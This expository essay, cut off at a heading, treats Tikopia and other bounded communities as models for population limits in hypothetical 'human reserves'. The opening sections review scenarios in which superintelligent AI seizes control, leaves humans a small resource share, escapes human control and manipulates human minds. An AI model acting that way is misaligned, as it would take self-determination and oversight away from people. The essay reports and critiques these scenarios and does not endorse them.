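# Self-governed population limits in bounded communities as a model for human reserves

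## Human reserves and the question of who limits numbers

A human reserve is a territory, or a share of resources, that stays in human use in a world that far more capable AI systems mostly run. Some writers imagine the whole Earth as parkland, with the machines in space, while others imagine a small ration of matter and energy inside a machine civilisation. These are forecasts; no such reserve exists, and no AI system today has the power to grant one, shrink one or decide how many people live in it. But a growing population would eventually outgrow a fixed share, so somebody would have to decide how many people there should be.

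Some small societies have already faced the problem of limiting their own numbers. A bounded community is a group that lives on land or income it cannot readily enlarge, with a known line between members and outsiders. The Pacific island of Tikopia is a much-cited example, and some mountain villages, monasteries and communes also fit. Writers use these communities as evidence because they are the closest recorded cases of people who, for generations, kept their own numbers within the limits of a fixed base. The comparison with human reserves may mislead, because these groups were tiny, used simple tools and mostly had no neighbour strong enough to overrule them at will.

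### Moravec's retirement plan

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an early and unusually detailed plan for a human reserve. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to match the general competence of people between 2030 and 2040, and the economy to need almost no human labour soon afterwards. In the extreme case, machines would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford because nobody earned wages. He proposed that governments tax the robot companies and pay out the proceeds as a pension, lowering the retirement age step by step until it reached birth.

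Robots would never get the vote in this scheme, so human voters would keep control of the tax law, which the companies would build into their own software. Residents of Earth could perfect their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who went past those bounds would give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth, but would leave with enough money to set up a homestead in space.

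Moravec kept these arrangements in his book *Robot* (1999). Dewdney's review in the Toronto *Globe and Mail*, *We, robots?* (1999), described the tax on robot corporations, the pensions from birth and the rule that ex-humans must leave the planet. Taylor (1998), reviewing the book for *Booklist*, called the Earth it depicts a nature refuge, which the robots leave behind as they colonise space. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reported a less flattering comparison by Moravec himself, who mused that people might end up with the status of animals in a preserve, or of pets.

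The tax also helps keep people alive. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage of *Robot* on what would happen without it. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving their prices beyond human reach. People who could not afford the necessities would die out, much as most of South America's marsupials did after the Panama land bridge let northern mammals in. Moravec thought government coercion could hold this off, "perhaps for a long while". Joy called this scenario a textbook dystopia.

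Moravec never claimed that the reserve would be permanent. In his own synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that people could induce "tame" superintelligences to support them for a time, but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones outside human control. He had been blunter a few years earlier. According to Platt's 1995 *Wired* profile, *Superhumanism*, he expected machines evolving freely in space to eventually want the planet for their own purposes, and did not think humanity would last long after that.

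Moravec proposed rules for taxes, corporate law and exile, but none for births. Each community, or "tribe" as he called it, would share out its own tax revenue, which would be limited because taxing too heavily would drive its companies away. Because pensions would start at birth, every newborn would add a claimant to that limited income. He discussed overpopulation as a cause of stress and violence among primates and city-dwellers, which he expected robot wealth to ease. Emigration to space would remove some claimants, but he thought voters might let a person send one copy to space while another stayed at home, in which case the number of claimants would not fall.

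### A reserve on sufferance

A newer version of the idea, found in debates about AI risk, drops both the tax and the vote. Superintelligent systems either seize control or are given it by people. They leave humans a tiny share of the available resources because they care about them slightly and giving up that share makes almost no difference to them. Advocates argue by analogy that few people would let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. They add that systems this capable would have no use for human labour, and so no reason to mistreat people as a by-product of exploiting them, as happens to animals on factory farms. Human life under this arrangement could be very good, but people could never enlarge their share, because even a superintelligence has a limited supply of matter.

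The scenario's weak point is its assumption that AI systems would care slightly about humans. A billionaire could give a stranger a few dollars without noticing the loss, but usually doesn't. Leaving sunlight for the Earth might be a comparably small sacrifice for a system that was enclosing the sun in solar collectors, and the system might not make it either. Defenders reply that humanity as a whole is far more conspicuous than one stranger, and that people do spend something on endangered species. These are fair points, but the outcome is still very sensitive to how much the systems care, which nobody can now estimate. If they care a little less than the scenario assumes, there is no reserve, and if they care a good deal more, humans get a real share of power and don't need one. Nobody has shown how wide the range between those two levels is.

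The two versions differ in who decides how many people there may be. A ceiling, as used here, is the largest number of people that a community or an outside power will allow. It is a self-chosen limit if institutions of the community it binds both make and enforce it, and an outside limit if a power it does not bind makes or enforces it. Moravec's voters could in principle pass a self-chosen limit. People who depend on a superintelligence's tolerance might be given a ceiling, or might receive a fixed ration and no instructions about how many may share it.

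Real cases would probably be harder to classify than the definitions suggest. Moravec predicted that robot companies, merely by competing for customers, would come to model human minds so well that they could steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". If an electorate in that condition voted for a birth limit, the limit would formally be self-chosen, but it is hard to say whether it would be self-chosen in any other sense. The outside power could also be human. Joy reproduced a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in which a small elite controls the machines and finds everyone else superfluous. In this scenario, a humane elite uses propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity is gone.

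### What growth does to a fixed share

A population that grows at a constant rate *g* a year multiplies by (1 + *g*)^*t* in *t* years. If the total share does not change, each person's part shrinks by the same factor. Suppose everyone starts with one hectare, or 10,000 square metres:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 1,000 years | One hectare each becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 2.7-fold | 3,700 m² |
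| 0.5% | about 140 years | 147-fold | 68 m² |
| 1% | about 70 years | 21,000-fold | 0.5 m² |

Nobody would notice population growth of 0.5% a year within a lifetime, but over a thousand years it would shrink each person's share of the land from a smallholding to the floor area of a modest flat. Starting with a larger reserve helps less than one might expect. A reserve ten times as large would reach the same crowding about 460 years later, and one a hundred times as large about 920 years later.

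An obvious objection is that the population may stop growing even if no one limits it. Replacement-level fertility, the number of births per woman at which each generation just replaces itself, is about 2.1 where few children die. Women in much of the world now have fewer children than that without any ceiling to make them. A rich reserve might shrink too, and a long decline would be a different kind of emergency. If it shrank by 0.5% a year, a population of one million would fall below 7,000 in a thousand years.

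Average growth rates can hide a small group that is growing, though. Moravec expected the human tribes to diverge wildly in custom, with some living as the Amish do today. Suppose a reserve has a million people, 99% of them in groups that shrink by 0.5% a year and 1% in a group that grows by 1%. The total falls for about 260 years, to roughly 400,000, then rises. By year 500 it has passed 1.5 million, nearly all of them descendants of the small group, and it is doubling every 70 years. The example assumes that children keep their parents' customs, which real children often do not, but a single growing group that does keep them is enough to reverse the decline.

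The longer people live, the fewer births a population limit allows. Replacement-level fertility holds a population steady only if old generations die as new ones arrive. If nobody died, two children per couple would add a generation about every thirty years. In a population that neither grows nor shrinks, the yearly birth rate equals one divided by life expectancy. A million people who live to 80 on average can have 12,500 births a year, but if they live to 1,000, they can have only 1,000 births. A reserve with a population ceiling and excellent medicine would therefore have hardly any children, and whoever controlled the ceiling would be rationing parenthood.

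### Malthus and the two kinds of check

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, whose sixth edition came out in 1826, the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus supposed that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, while the food from a limited territory can at best grow by the same amount in each such period. He applied this to Britain as if nobody could leave. Its eleven million people would become 176 million in a century, with food for 55 million. A later chapter deals with the islands of the South Sea, so people have looked to islands for answers about population limits for about as long as the theory has existed.

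The food half of Malthus's calculation has not held up. Britain now holds roughly six times his eleven million people, because crop yields rose far beyond what he thought possible and because it imports grain. In modern terms, its carrying capacity rose. Carrying capacity is the number of people a piece of land can feed, and it depends on crops, techniques and diet. A community, by contrast, chooses its population ceiling, and may set it far below what the land could feed, to keep some slack for bad years or because it likes space. Capable machines might raise a reserve's carrying capacity enormously, but they could not raise it for ever on a fixed ration of matter and energy, and compound population growth would use up each gain.

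Something always keeps populations from growing as fast as they could, and Malthus divided these checks into two kinds. Preventive checks, such as marrying late or never marrying, lower births. Positive checks raise deaths, and they include famine, plague, war, exhausting work and the bad nursing of children. He argued that the two vary inversely, so that fewer people die early where births are held down, and there is little need for restraint where disease already kills many. He thought the voluntary preventive check was peculiar to human beings, who can look at a neighbour's seven or eight hungry children and calculate whether they could feed as many. The only form of it he approved of was postponing marriage and staying chaste until then, and he classed the others as vice.

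Malthus described population pressure in practice as a cycle, less tidy than his ratios. When food that used to support eleven million people must feed eleven and a half million, the poor eat worse, wages fall, marriage becomes harder to afford and population growth slows. Cheap labour meanwhile encourages farmers to break new ground, until food catches up and the cycle starts again. Distress comes before restraint and falls mostly on the poor. Malthus complained that historians, who wrote mainly about the higher classes, had hardly recorded it. Histories of supposedly well-regulated islands may have the same gap.

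Malthus also described a bounded people with a stronger neighbour. He wrote that as the United States grew, settlers would drive the Indians further and further back until none were left. He was largely right about the loss of land, but the Indians survived. A weaker people's share of land stays fixed only while the stronger party leaves it alone, so the calculations above, which hold the reserve constant for a thousand years, are somewhat optimistic.

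### Legitimacy and durability

If a reserve needs a population ceiling, the case for letting the inhabitants set it rests on two claims. The legitimacy claim is that people have better reason to accept a limit as binding if they choose it themselves than if an outside AI power imposes it. The durability claim is that a self-chosen limit lasts longer. These claims need different evidence. Historians can sometimes work out how long a marriage rule lasted by dating its beginning and end, but whether the people under it had good reason to obey depends on whether they consented and who bore the burden.

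Whether a population limit is legitimate and whether it lasts are separate questions. A community might agree on two children per couple by a fair vote, and its grandchildren might repeal the rule by an equally fair one. An AI system that does not age or stand for election might enforce a ceiling for ten thousand years with no right to do so. A self-chosen limit might also last because the people it burdens most have no say in it. A village can hold its numbers steady for centuries by forbidding younger sons to marry, as long as the younger sons have no say in the rule.

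## When a population can be said to regulate itself

A population can stay level for centuries without anyone intending it. Hungry people may die younger until deaths match births, or a custom with a different purpose may happen to space births out. People may also see the land filling up and have fewer children because of it. A steady headcount alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but only the last resembles what the inhabitants of a reserve would have to do to stay under a limit they set themselves.

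### Telling the cases apart

Some diseases lower births as well as raising deaths, so their effects can be mistaken for deliberate restraint. Brewis (1995), in *Fertility and Analogy in Pacific Palaeodemography*, collected figures on family size from Pacific islands. On Ulithi, an atoll in the western Pacific, women past childbearing age in 1949 had borne an average of 1.05 children each, and 58% of them had never had a live birth. In Utwe, on the island of Kosrae, the average for women of the preceding decades was 8.3. Gonorrhoea, which ships' crews had brought to the region, was widespread on Ulithi and rare on Kosrae.

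Customs can mislead in the same way. Many societies have forbidden couples to have sex for months or years after a birth, usually to protect the nursing child. Such a rule spaces births by the same interval whether an island is sparsely populated or crowded, so it slows growth without regulating the population's size.

Self-regulation, as used here, means holding numbers down through practices that respond to crowding, before hunger or disease does so. It doesn't require a plan. If couples in a valley wait to marry until a farm falls vacant, they will wait longer and have fewer children as the valley fills, even if nobody has set a target. A self-chosen limit also has a target that people know, such as a number of households or people, and a rule to enforce it.

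The most important test is whether the practice responds to density. A self-regulating practice should become stricter as land per person shrinks and loosen after a cyclone or epidemic reduces the population. Showing this requires observations from at least two dates, or a comparison between crowded and uncrowded communities with similar customs, so a single visitor's description is not enough, however detailed.

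The case for a self-chosen limit is much stronger if people know that the land can feed only so many and give this as their reason for delaying a marriage or exposing a baby. But the couples waiting for farms respond to crowding without thinking about how many people the land can feed, and people's stated reasons are not always their real ones.

Enforcement is the easiest of the three to observe, because a visitor can usually see who makes the unwilling comply. By itself it proves little about population, since communities enforce all sorts of rules about sex and marriage. But it does distinguish a limit from private decisions that happen to have the same effect.

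### Eighty years of argument

Alexander Carr-Saunders, a British biologist who turned to sociology, made the general case for self-regulation in *The Population Problem* (1922). He thought that early societies used abortion, infanticide and long abstention from sex to stay near an "optimum number", the population at which the average return per head was highest. In his account, groups whose customs kept them near this number would be better fed and stronger, and would displace the others, without anybody having calculated the optimum.

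The zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards extended the idea to animals in 1962. He proposed that territories, pecking orders and mass gatherings of birds let animals gauge their density and hold back from breeding before they exhaust their food. Most biologists came to reject the mechanism, because an animal that holds back leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that doesn't, so the restraint tends to die out. Human groups can punish members who don't hold back, which these birds do not do, but they would have to keep punishing them for as long as they wanted the limit.

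The best general argument for some kind of regulation is that births and deaths were nearly equal on average for thousands of years. From about ten thousand years ago until 1750, the human population grew by roughly 0.05% a year. With 40 births a year per thousand people, there must have been 39.5 deaths, a match that seems too close to be accidental. But the long-run average doesn't show whether growth was steady. A population that grows by 0.5% a year and loses half its members every 140 years also has an average growth of about zero, and its people may never have restrained themselves.

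Douglas (1966), in *Population control in primitive groups*, agreed that human groups limit births but argued that they do so to protect scarce social goods, such as rank and the wealth that goes with it, and seldom because of food. The Nambudiri Brahmins of Kerala, a rich landowning caste in no danger of hunger, fit this account. They let only the eldest son marry within the caste, so that estates passed on undivided, and many of their daughters never married. This complicates the density test, because a group may be responding to crowding at the top of society while there is plenty of land and food lower down.

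In *The Myth of Population Regulation* (1979), the anthropologists Daniel Bates and Susan Lees objected that researchers inferred regulation from stability, or from the mere existence of infanticide and sexual taboos, when parents might have had reasons unrelated to the size of the group. John and Bruce Caldwell reviewed the theory and field evidence for deliberate control among hunter-gatherers in *Pretransitional population control and equilibrium* (2003) and found the case "not proven". They argued that high fertility and ordinary Malthusian constraints could also produce the healthy adults that had seemed to be evidence of small, well-spaced families. Under those conditions, most adults would be reasonably robust, while many children died and life expectancy was short.

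The sceptics make the stronger case about small societies in general, but their case is weaker against particular communities. The lack of proof that hunter-gatherers regulated their numbers is weak evidence about farmers on a small island or monks with a statute, because hunter-gatherers left no written rules and could often move on. Much of Douglas's version is also compatible with the sceptics' objections. Parents who want to keep an estate whole are following private interests, as Bates and Lees would expect, and they may still have fewer children when estates are scarce.

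### Compulsory abortion among the Siraya

The Siraya of southern Taiwan had a rule that at first looks like a severe, self-chosen limit on population. The Dutch missionary Candidius described it in 1628. According to Götmark's *Do three Pacific islands provide lessons for achieving a sustainable human population?*, women could not give birth until they were somewhere between 31 and 36, and priestesses ended earlier pregnancies by massaging the womb hard over several days until the fetus died. Malthus and others took this for a way islanders limited their population.

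In a 1995 monograph, John Shepherd explained the Siraya's abortions by their marriage system and the stages of a man's life. Men married at 20 or 21 but lived apart from their wives, visiting them at night. They spent the next two decades hunting deer and fighting other villages, and taking heads brought them status. They moved in with their wives only at 40 or 50, and by then childbearing was allowed. In Shepherd's view, the abortions were part of a system that made younger men better warriors by keeping them free of family life. He also noted that the population was fairly sparse, that food was easy to get and that there was no sign of starvation. Götmark, writing for the Overpopulation Project, a group that favours smaller populations, objects that population control might have produced these healthy conditions.

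The objection is partly fair, because successful regulation would leave people well fed and uncrowded. But if low density counted as evidence for the theory and high density as evidence that regulation was needed, the theory would be almost impossible to refute. The tests help here. The Siraya rule was certainly enforced, but Götmark reports no Siraya remark about land or numbers, and we cannot tell from a description written in 1628 whether the priestesses would have let women give birth younger after an epidemic.

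The arithmetic is also a problem. A woman who starts childbearing at about 33 might have three children. Three births per woman replace a generation only if about two-thirds of children live to become parents, and few populations before modern medicine had such high survival. If the Siraya had followed the rule strictly, their population would probably have shrunk even though deer were plentiful. Either Candidius overstated how strictly they kept it, or they were not adjusting their births to the land. On present evidence, the custom lowered births for other reasons.

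Priestesses carried out the abortions, but Shepherd thought women welcomed, or at least accepted, the Christian marriage that the Dutch later introduced. If he was right, local women can enforce a rule that most women living under it do not support.

### Why better harvests do not end hunger

What happens to a bounded farming population that does not regulate itself? The population biologist Shripad Tuljapurkar, with Charlotte Lee, Cedric Puleston and others, built a model to find out. It runs forward a year at a time:

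1. Count the people of each age, and work out how much farm labour they can supply and how much food they need.
2. Convert the labour into cultivated land, with each extra worker adding less as the land fills up, and the land into food.
3. Divide the food available by the food needed. The result is the food ratio, *E*.
4. If *E* is 1 or more, people give birth and die at their well-fed rates. If it is below 1, births fall and deaths rise, slightly at first and then steeply between about 0.8 and 0.5. Apply these rates and start again with next year's population.

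The ratio of food produced to food needed is *E* = *YAF* / *cN*, where *Y* is the yield per hectare, *A* the arable area, *F* the fraction of it under crops, *c* the average food need per person and *N* the population. Puleston and Winterhalder (2019), in *Demography, Environment, and Human Behavior*, point out that the older logistic equation, which gives an S-shaped curve, needs a carrying capacity as an input. Here the calculation produces the final population, and *E* also measures how well people are living.

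*The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models 20 settlers on 1,000 hectares of good land. When well fed, they live to 45 on average, and women have nearly five children each, 2.44 of them daughters. For 346 years they have more than enough food. Then *E* drops below 1, and within about fifty years growth has nearly stopped, at 13,509 people who get 67% of the food they need. Life expectancy has fallen to 30. Most of the adjustment comes through deaths, which rise from 19 to 33 a year per thousand people, while births fall only from 37 to 33.

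A better crop would relieve these settlers' hunger only temporarily. Growth stops when births equal deaths, and the level of hunger at which that happens depends on people's well-fed birth and death rates and on how strongly hunger changes them, not on yield or area. For these settlers, it is always *E* = 0.668. If a new crop yields three times as much, *E* jumps, deaths fall and the population grows until *E* is back at 0.668. With nearly all the land under crops, *F* is close to 1 and the equation gives *N* as about *YA* / (0.668*c*), so tripling the yield roughly triples the number of people, each as hungry as before. Extra land has the same effect. Ten times the area supports 135,090 people on the same inadequate diet and delays the hunger by 131 years.

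Lower fertility does change the answer. With fewer births to offset, it takes fewer deaths to stop growth, so numbers level off while people are still eating comparatively well. Because each person eats more, the same harvest supports fewer of them. Puleston and Tuljapurkar (2008), in *Population and prehistory II*, had already found fertility control to be among the most powerful influences on hunger at equilibrium, and had found that every gain against hunger came with a smaller population. The 2014 simulations give the sizes of these effects:

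| What varies | Final population | Food, as share of need | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield of 7,000 kcal per hectare per day | 2,799 | 67% | 30 |
| Yield of 21,000 kcal per hectare per day | 13,509 | 67% | 30 |
| 2 daughters per woman when well fed | 12,247 | 73% | 35 |
| 3 daughters | 14,601 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 daughters | 15,956 | 58% | 20 |
| Well-fed life expectancy of 30 | 10,441 | 85% | 27 |
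| Well-fed life expectancy of 60 | 16,075 | 56% | 34 |

The last two rows show a problem for anyone planning a reserve with excellent medicine. People who would live to 60 if well fed end up hungrier than people who would live to 30, because disease kills fewer of them and hunger kills more, though they still live somewhat longer. This doesn't apply to a population whose fertility is at or below replacement even when well fed.

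Even two daughters per woman is too many to avoid hunger altogether. At the settlers' well-fed death rates, births and deaths would balance at about three children per woman, or one and a half daughters. The settlers could then stop growing at whatever number they preferred. To have the largest surplus for temples, feasts or bad years, they would have had to stop in year 293, at 3,382 people, a quarter of the number who eventually lived there in hunger.

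People seem to have little reason to limit births before food runs short. Life expectancy and infant survival stay the same until then, and Puleston and colleagues argue that a shrinking surplus is a weak signal to people who still have more than enough. Once hunger starts, two or three generations remain, which they think is too short for big projects such as terracing or irrigation. A limit on births can start sooner than these projects, but a fast-growing population has so many young people that it would keep growing for decades even if every couple dropped to replacement level at once. Practices that respond only to hunger therefore come late. Practices of the kind Douglas described may do better, because a family can run out of estates to hand on, or good plots near the village, long before food runs short.

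The model assumes a constant climate, uniform land, and food shared in proportion to need, which makes hunger much more equal than it has usually been. It also assumes that yields don't change as people crowd together. The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that crowded farmers raise yields by shortening their fallows and working harder on each plot. Puleston and Winterhalder regard the evidence for her view as mixed, but no more so than the evidence for Malthus's. If she is right, hunger comes later, but on fixed land it still comes. A more serious doubt is how often any real population reached the model's end state. According to *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* (2016), climate, migration, disease and war often kept early populations far from equilibrium.

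The timing has some support. In Hawaii, farmers had filled the best land by about 1500, some four centuries after growth began, and population growth then slowed sharply. On Rapa Nui (Easter Island), which people probably settled around 1200, expansion onto poorer land stopped some time after 1600. Puleston and Winterhalder call such results encouraging. The Hawaiian match is less impressive because the model's standard settings came from a Hawaiian field system. Growth would also slow on full land whether people were dying of hunger or having fewer children, so the dates don't show which of these happened.

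### Atolls below capacity

In 1974 the geographer Tim Bayliss-Smith estimated how many people the Polynesian outlier atolls could have fed. These are small coral islands far to the west of the main Polynesian groups. He set out the ecological and cultural constraints on food production, then calculated each island's potential population from its area of farmland, the land's productivity and the local diet. He concluded that before contact with Europeans, the outliers and other atolls held about 70–80% of the people they could have supported. He thought this agreed well with ethnographic reports of islanders keeping their numbers in balance.

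Invented figures show how such a calculation works. If an island has 40 hectares of gardens and each hectare yields 5 million kilocalories a year, the total is 200 million. If each person eats 800,000 kilocalories a year, three-quarters of it from the land and the rest from the sea, the island can feed 333 people, and a population of 250 is at 75% of that limit. But if the gardens yielded a quarter less than assumed, those 250 people were already at the limit. The headcount is uncertain too, since nobody took censuses before contact.

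If the 70–80% figure is right, it is good evidence against steady hunger holding numbers down. The unregulated settlers ended up far above capacity in this sense, with 13,509 people on 1,000 hectares that could properly feed about 9,000. But harvests on an atoll vary a lot. When Puleston and Winterhalder let yields vary at random around the same average, the long-run population fell, while average food and life expectancy improved. Famine cuts a population quickly and recovery is slow, so even without birth control, people spend much of their time below capacity and fairly well fed. In Lee, Puleston and Tuljapurkar's *Population and prehistory III* (2009), variable harvests also slowed the growth of expanding populations, though with little effect on average hunger.

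Brewis made the corresponding case from Pacific history, and thought that island populations had been in more or less constant flux, with a tendency to grow. A famine in 1916–17 killed 20% of the people of Kapingamarangi, a Polynesian outlier. A typhoon in the mid-1800s killed so many on Mokil and Pingelap that geneticists could still find traces of it in the islanders more than a century later. The anthropologist Jane Underwood proposed that Nauru had a long history of rapid growth, interrupted by droughts and perhaps wars. The archaeologist Patrick Kirch, by contrast, had argued in 1984 that island populations grew fast after settlement and then levelled off, because cultural and natural mechanisms held them nearly static. His example of a dense, regulated population was nineteenth-century Tikopia, also a Polynesian outlier, and two critics accused him of misusing a special case.

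The evidence for these disasters all comes from after European contact or, in Nauru's case, from a reconstruction. Brewis argues that it can still be used to infer earlier conditions because cyclones and droughts also struck the islands in earlier centuries, which seems reasonable. A population that occasionally loses a fifth of its people would often be at about 80% of capacity, so on this evidence the 70–80% figure does not show that the islanders regulated themselves.

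Islanders who limited their own numbers would still have lost people to typhoons, so storm deaths don't rule out such a limit. After a storm, they would have had reason to relax their rules until the population recovered. Finding out whether they did would require a record of the rules and the headcount before and after a disaster, or at least at two dates. No such record exists for most atolls. Tikopia comes closer than most islands, because an anthropologist lived there in 1928–29, counted its people and returned in 1952, shortly after a cyclone and during a famine.

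## Tikopia before and after the mission

Most of what outsiders believe about birth control on Tikopia comes from the New Zealand anthropologist Raymond Firth or from people who had read him. The chapter "A Modern Population Problem" in his *We, the Tikopia* (1936) describes how the islanders held down marriages and births, and later writers made the island a standard example of a people who kept to their own population limit for centuries. There is good evidence that Tikopians restrained births, and that food was one of their reasons. The evidence that this kept the population steady for centuries is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence that anyone set a specific limit.

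### The island and its chiefs

Tikopia is an extinct volcano of 4.6 square kilometres in the far southeast of the Solomon Islands. Firth's encyclopedia entry *Tikopia* puts the island's mid-twentieth-century density at about 300 people per square kilometre, which made its leaders fear food shortages. More than twenty villages stand on the sandy strip below the hills. Vanikoro, the nearest larger island, is 225 kilometres away, a dangerous journey in a small canoe.

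Most of the farmland is a planted forest. Fruit and nut trees form the canopy, and yams and other root crops grow in their shade, so the island looks wild although people can eat nearly everything that grows there. Tikopians also ferment breadfruit in pits so they have food after a storm. *The Subsistence Fishery Productivity and Marine Resource Knowledge of Resettled Polynesians* (Quinn and Mataki, 1999) reports that the land alone cannot meet the islanders' daily needs, so they also depend on fish. Mataki is Tikopian and grew up in a settlement that migrants founded abroad.

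Each orchard and garden plot belongs to a lineage, a group of families that trace their descent through men. Land passes from father to sons. The eldest is in charge of it, and his brothers share its use. By old custom, anyone may plant a vacant garden for a season in return for part of the crop, but permanent transfers are rare and sales unknown.

Four hereditary chiefs, each the head of a clan, held ritual authority over the land and, in an emergency, absolute power over their people. Their executive officers, usually brothers or cousins, kept order and called public assemblies. The chiefs had no soldiers and grew their own food like everybody else. They relied on public opinion and on the belief that breaking a chief's taboo would bring illness or bad luck. Men held every political and ritual office.

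### Who could marry, and who decided

Two Hungarian researchers drew together the practices that Firth and his colleagues had recorded. Takács-Sánta and Bódi (2016), in *Tikopia társadalma, amely elkerülte a közlegelők tragédiáját*, whose title calls Tikopia the society that avoided the tragedy of the commons, give enough detail to work out, for most of them, who made the decision and who lived with it:

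| Practice | Who decided | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The man, mostly | The woman, if it failed |
| Celibacy | The head of the family, for young men; some women, to avoid becoming a second wife | Younger sons of families with little land, and women left without husbands |
| Abortion | Unclear; only for pregnancies outside marriage | Unmarried women |
| Infanticide | The father | The infant, and a mother who had no right to refuse |
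| Sea voyages | The voyager, often to escape famine, shame or a chief's sentence | The voyagers, few of whom survived |
| Expulsion | A chief, for offences such as theft | The person expelled |

They also list suicide, but people who killed themselves were not following a rule about population size. Expulsion is also a doubtful example, because a chief who banished a thief was punishing theft, even if the population fell as a result.

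Restricting marriage was the main control on population. Unmarried people could have sex but were not supposed to have children, so a family head who told a younger son not to marry was in effect telling him not to become a father. The family's land then passed to his elder brother's children. Firth's impression, which was not based on a count, was that poorer families gave this order more often than richer ones. This is some evidence that families limited births in response to land shortage. Men of rank, meanwhile, often had more than one wife. The burden fell on the young, the poor and women, who had the least say.

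The chiefs backed these family decisions with a public address, or *fono*. Firth recorded one from the yearly religious rites in which the speaker urged married people to keep their families small. The American geographer Jared Diamond made this famous in *Collapse* (2005), writing that the chiefs preached zero population growth. Diamond gave the approved family size variously as four children, one boy and one girl, or one boy and one or two girls. He added that couples thought it wrong to keep having children once their eldest son was old enough to marry. Takács-Sánta and Bódi give only the limit of four, which they say families rarely exceeded.

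These versions would have had very different results. Suppose seven in ten children grew up and seven in ten women married. If each wife had four children, the average woman would leave 0.98 daughters who reached adulthood, and the population would hold almost steady. With two children each, the figure would be 0.49, and the population would halve every generation. The address probably set out an ideal that most families exceeded. The four-child norm would have kept the population level only because many people never married.

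One of Firth's informants told him that people matched the number of their children to their orchards, because a family with too many children would steal, and stealing would end in killing. This comes close to passing the test of stated reasons, although it concerns each family's land and not the island's.

Takács-Sánta and Bódi compare Tikopia to the open pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons, where herders each add cows until the grass gives out. Hardin also wrote that no thriving population had kept its growth at zero for any length of time, and Takács-Sánta and Bódi reply that Tikopia did. In their comparison, the islanders are the cows and decide how many calves to have. But Tikopia was not an open pasture, because every lineage owned its orchards. A couple with eight children mostly divided up their own inheritance, and theft was the main way they could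 burden their neighbours. That may be why the informant worried about stealing, and why chiefs punished it so severely.

Takács-Sánta and Bódi go further and claim that the islanders worked out how many people the land could feed, settled on about 1,200 and used every means to stay at that number. As evidence that the number was right, they cite the trouble that followed when the practices lapsed. This would show that the island could be overpopulated, but not that anybody had chosen a number beforehand. The earliest full count that anyone cites is Firth's. Even without a census, chiefs could see whether taro was short and tell everyone to have fewer children, but this is self-regulation with public encouragement, not a population ceiling.

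### How long numbers held steady

People have lived on Tikopia for about 3,000 years. The archaeologists Patrick Kirch and Douglas Yen divided that time into phases, which Takács-Sánta and Bódi summarise. The earliest settlers burned the forest for gardens and ate the wildlife. They had wiped out most of the nesting birds by about 500 BC, and turtles were gone by about 200 BC. From about 100 BC people raised pigs and gradually moved to planted forest. Around 1600 they killed all the pigs. According to oral tradition, they did this because the pigs ate food that people needed, dug up gardens, and were becoming a privilege of the chiefs.

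The slaughter of the pigs suggests that the islanders could make a hard decision together and stick to it. It is less clear that they limited births in the same way and for as long, because the dates for birth control are guesses. Takács-Sánta and Bódi put its start at around AD 1000. Götmark puts it "probably" in the long phase before 1200, but also writes of measures against overpopulation around 1600. Excavation is unlikely to settle the question, because a rule that younger sons may not marry leaves no archaeological evidence.

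The community also changed over time. Firth's entry says the last phase before European contact seems to have resulted from a separate immigration, and Quinn and Mataki write that Polynesian newcomers, who began arriving about 800 years ago, gradually eliminated the earlier inhabitants. By their dates, one group, Nga Ravenga, was slaughtered and eaten around 1700, and another, Nga Faea, put to sea around 1725 with about a hundred people because land was short. Quinn and Mataki misdate the first European sighting, which was in 1606, by more than 170 years, so their other dates may also be rough.

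Quinn and Mataki describe Nga Faea's departure as a ritual suicide, but in Diamond's version the group was fleeing attackers. He traces both episodes to the closing of a saltwater bay, which became a lake and lost its fish and shellfish, so the people living beside it went hungry and seized land from others. If he is right, the survivors got more land per head by killing or driving out their neighbours, which Malthus would have counted as a positive check. Any period of peaceful restraint would then have begun no more than about two hundred years before Firth arrived.

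A few remarks by sailors survive from the early part of those two centuries. Peter Dillon, a ship's captain, left three passengers on Tikopia in 1813 and came back in 1826 and 1827. He thought there were at least three women to every man. When he asked why, he learned that parents killed every boy after the first two, because otherwise the island could not feed its people. One of the passengers, a Prussian named Martin Bushart, had lived there for thirteen years by 1826, so Dillon had a better chance of learning about local customs than most captains.

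The rule cannot explain the ratio, because even if every woman had six children and the parents kept only the first two boys, there would be only about 1.6 girls for each boy. Some men may have been away or out of sight. The rule was also an odd way to limit a population, because future births depend mainly on the number of women, and a man on Tikopia could have several wives. It makes more sense as a limit on heirs, since land passed through sons. Dillon's report is still valuable because he wrote it before any mission reached the island and a century before Firth. The reason he heard for the killings was about food.

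The French explorer Dumont d'Urville visited in 1828 and, according to Quinn and Mataki, estimated the population at 400 to 500. Disease then killed about 115 people. The Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Tikopia Island*, which attributes the deaths to diseases that the French brought, puts the loss at about a tenth of the population. If 115 people were a tenth, the island had about 1,150 inhabitants, more than twice d'Urville's estimate.

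The claim of stability depends heavily on which of these estimates is right. If there were about 1,150 people in 1828 and 1,280 in 1929, the population changed little over the century, apart from the epidemic and the recovery. If there were 450 before the epidemic, the population nearly tripled, growing about 1.0% a year measured from before the deaths or 1.3% from after them. In that case the islanders were not holding their numbers level, though they might have been refilling an island emptied by an earlier disaster.

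The larger figure seems more likely. D'Urville was a passing visitor, and Dillon had found the island "thickly inhabited" in 1813. In *Tikopia Ritual and Belief*, Firth gives the census total as 1,288 and judges from genealogies and recent births and deaths that the population was "stable, or slightly increasing". Growth of 1% a year would have added about thirteen people annually, which he would probably have noticed. This evidence does not show that the population was stable before the nineteenth century, and no counts support the popular picture that it stayed near 1,200 for many hundreds of years.

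### What Raymond said

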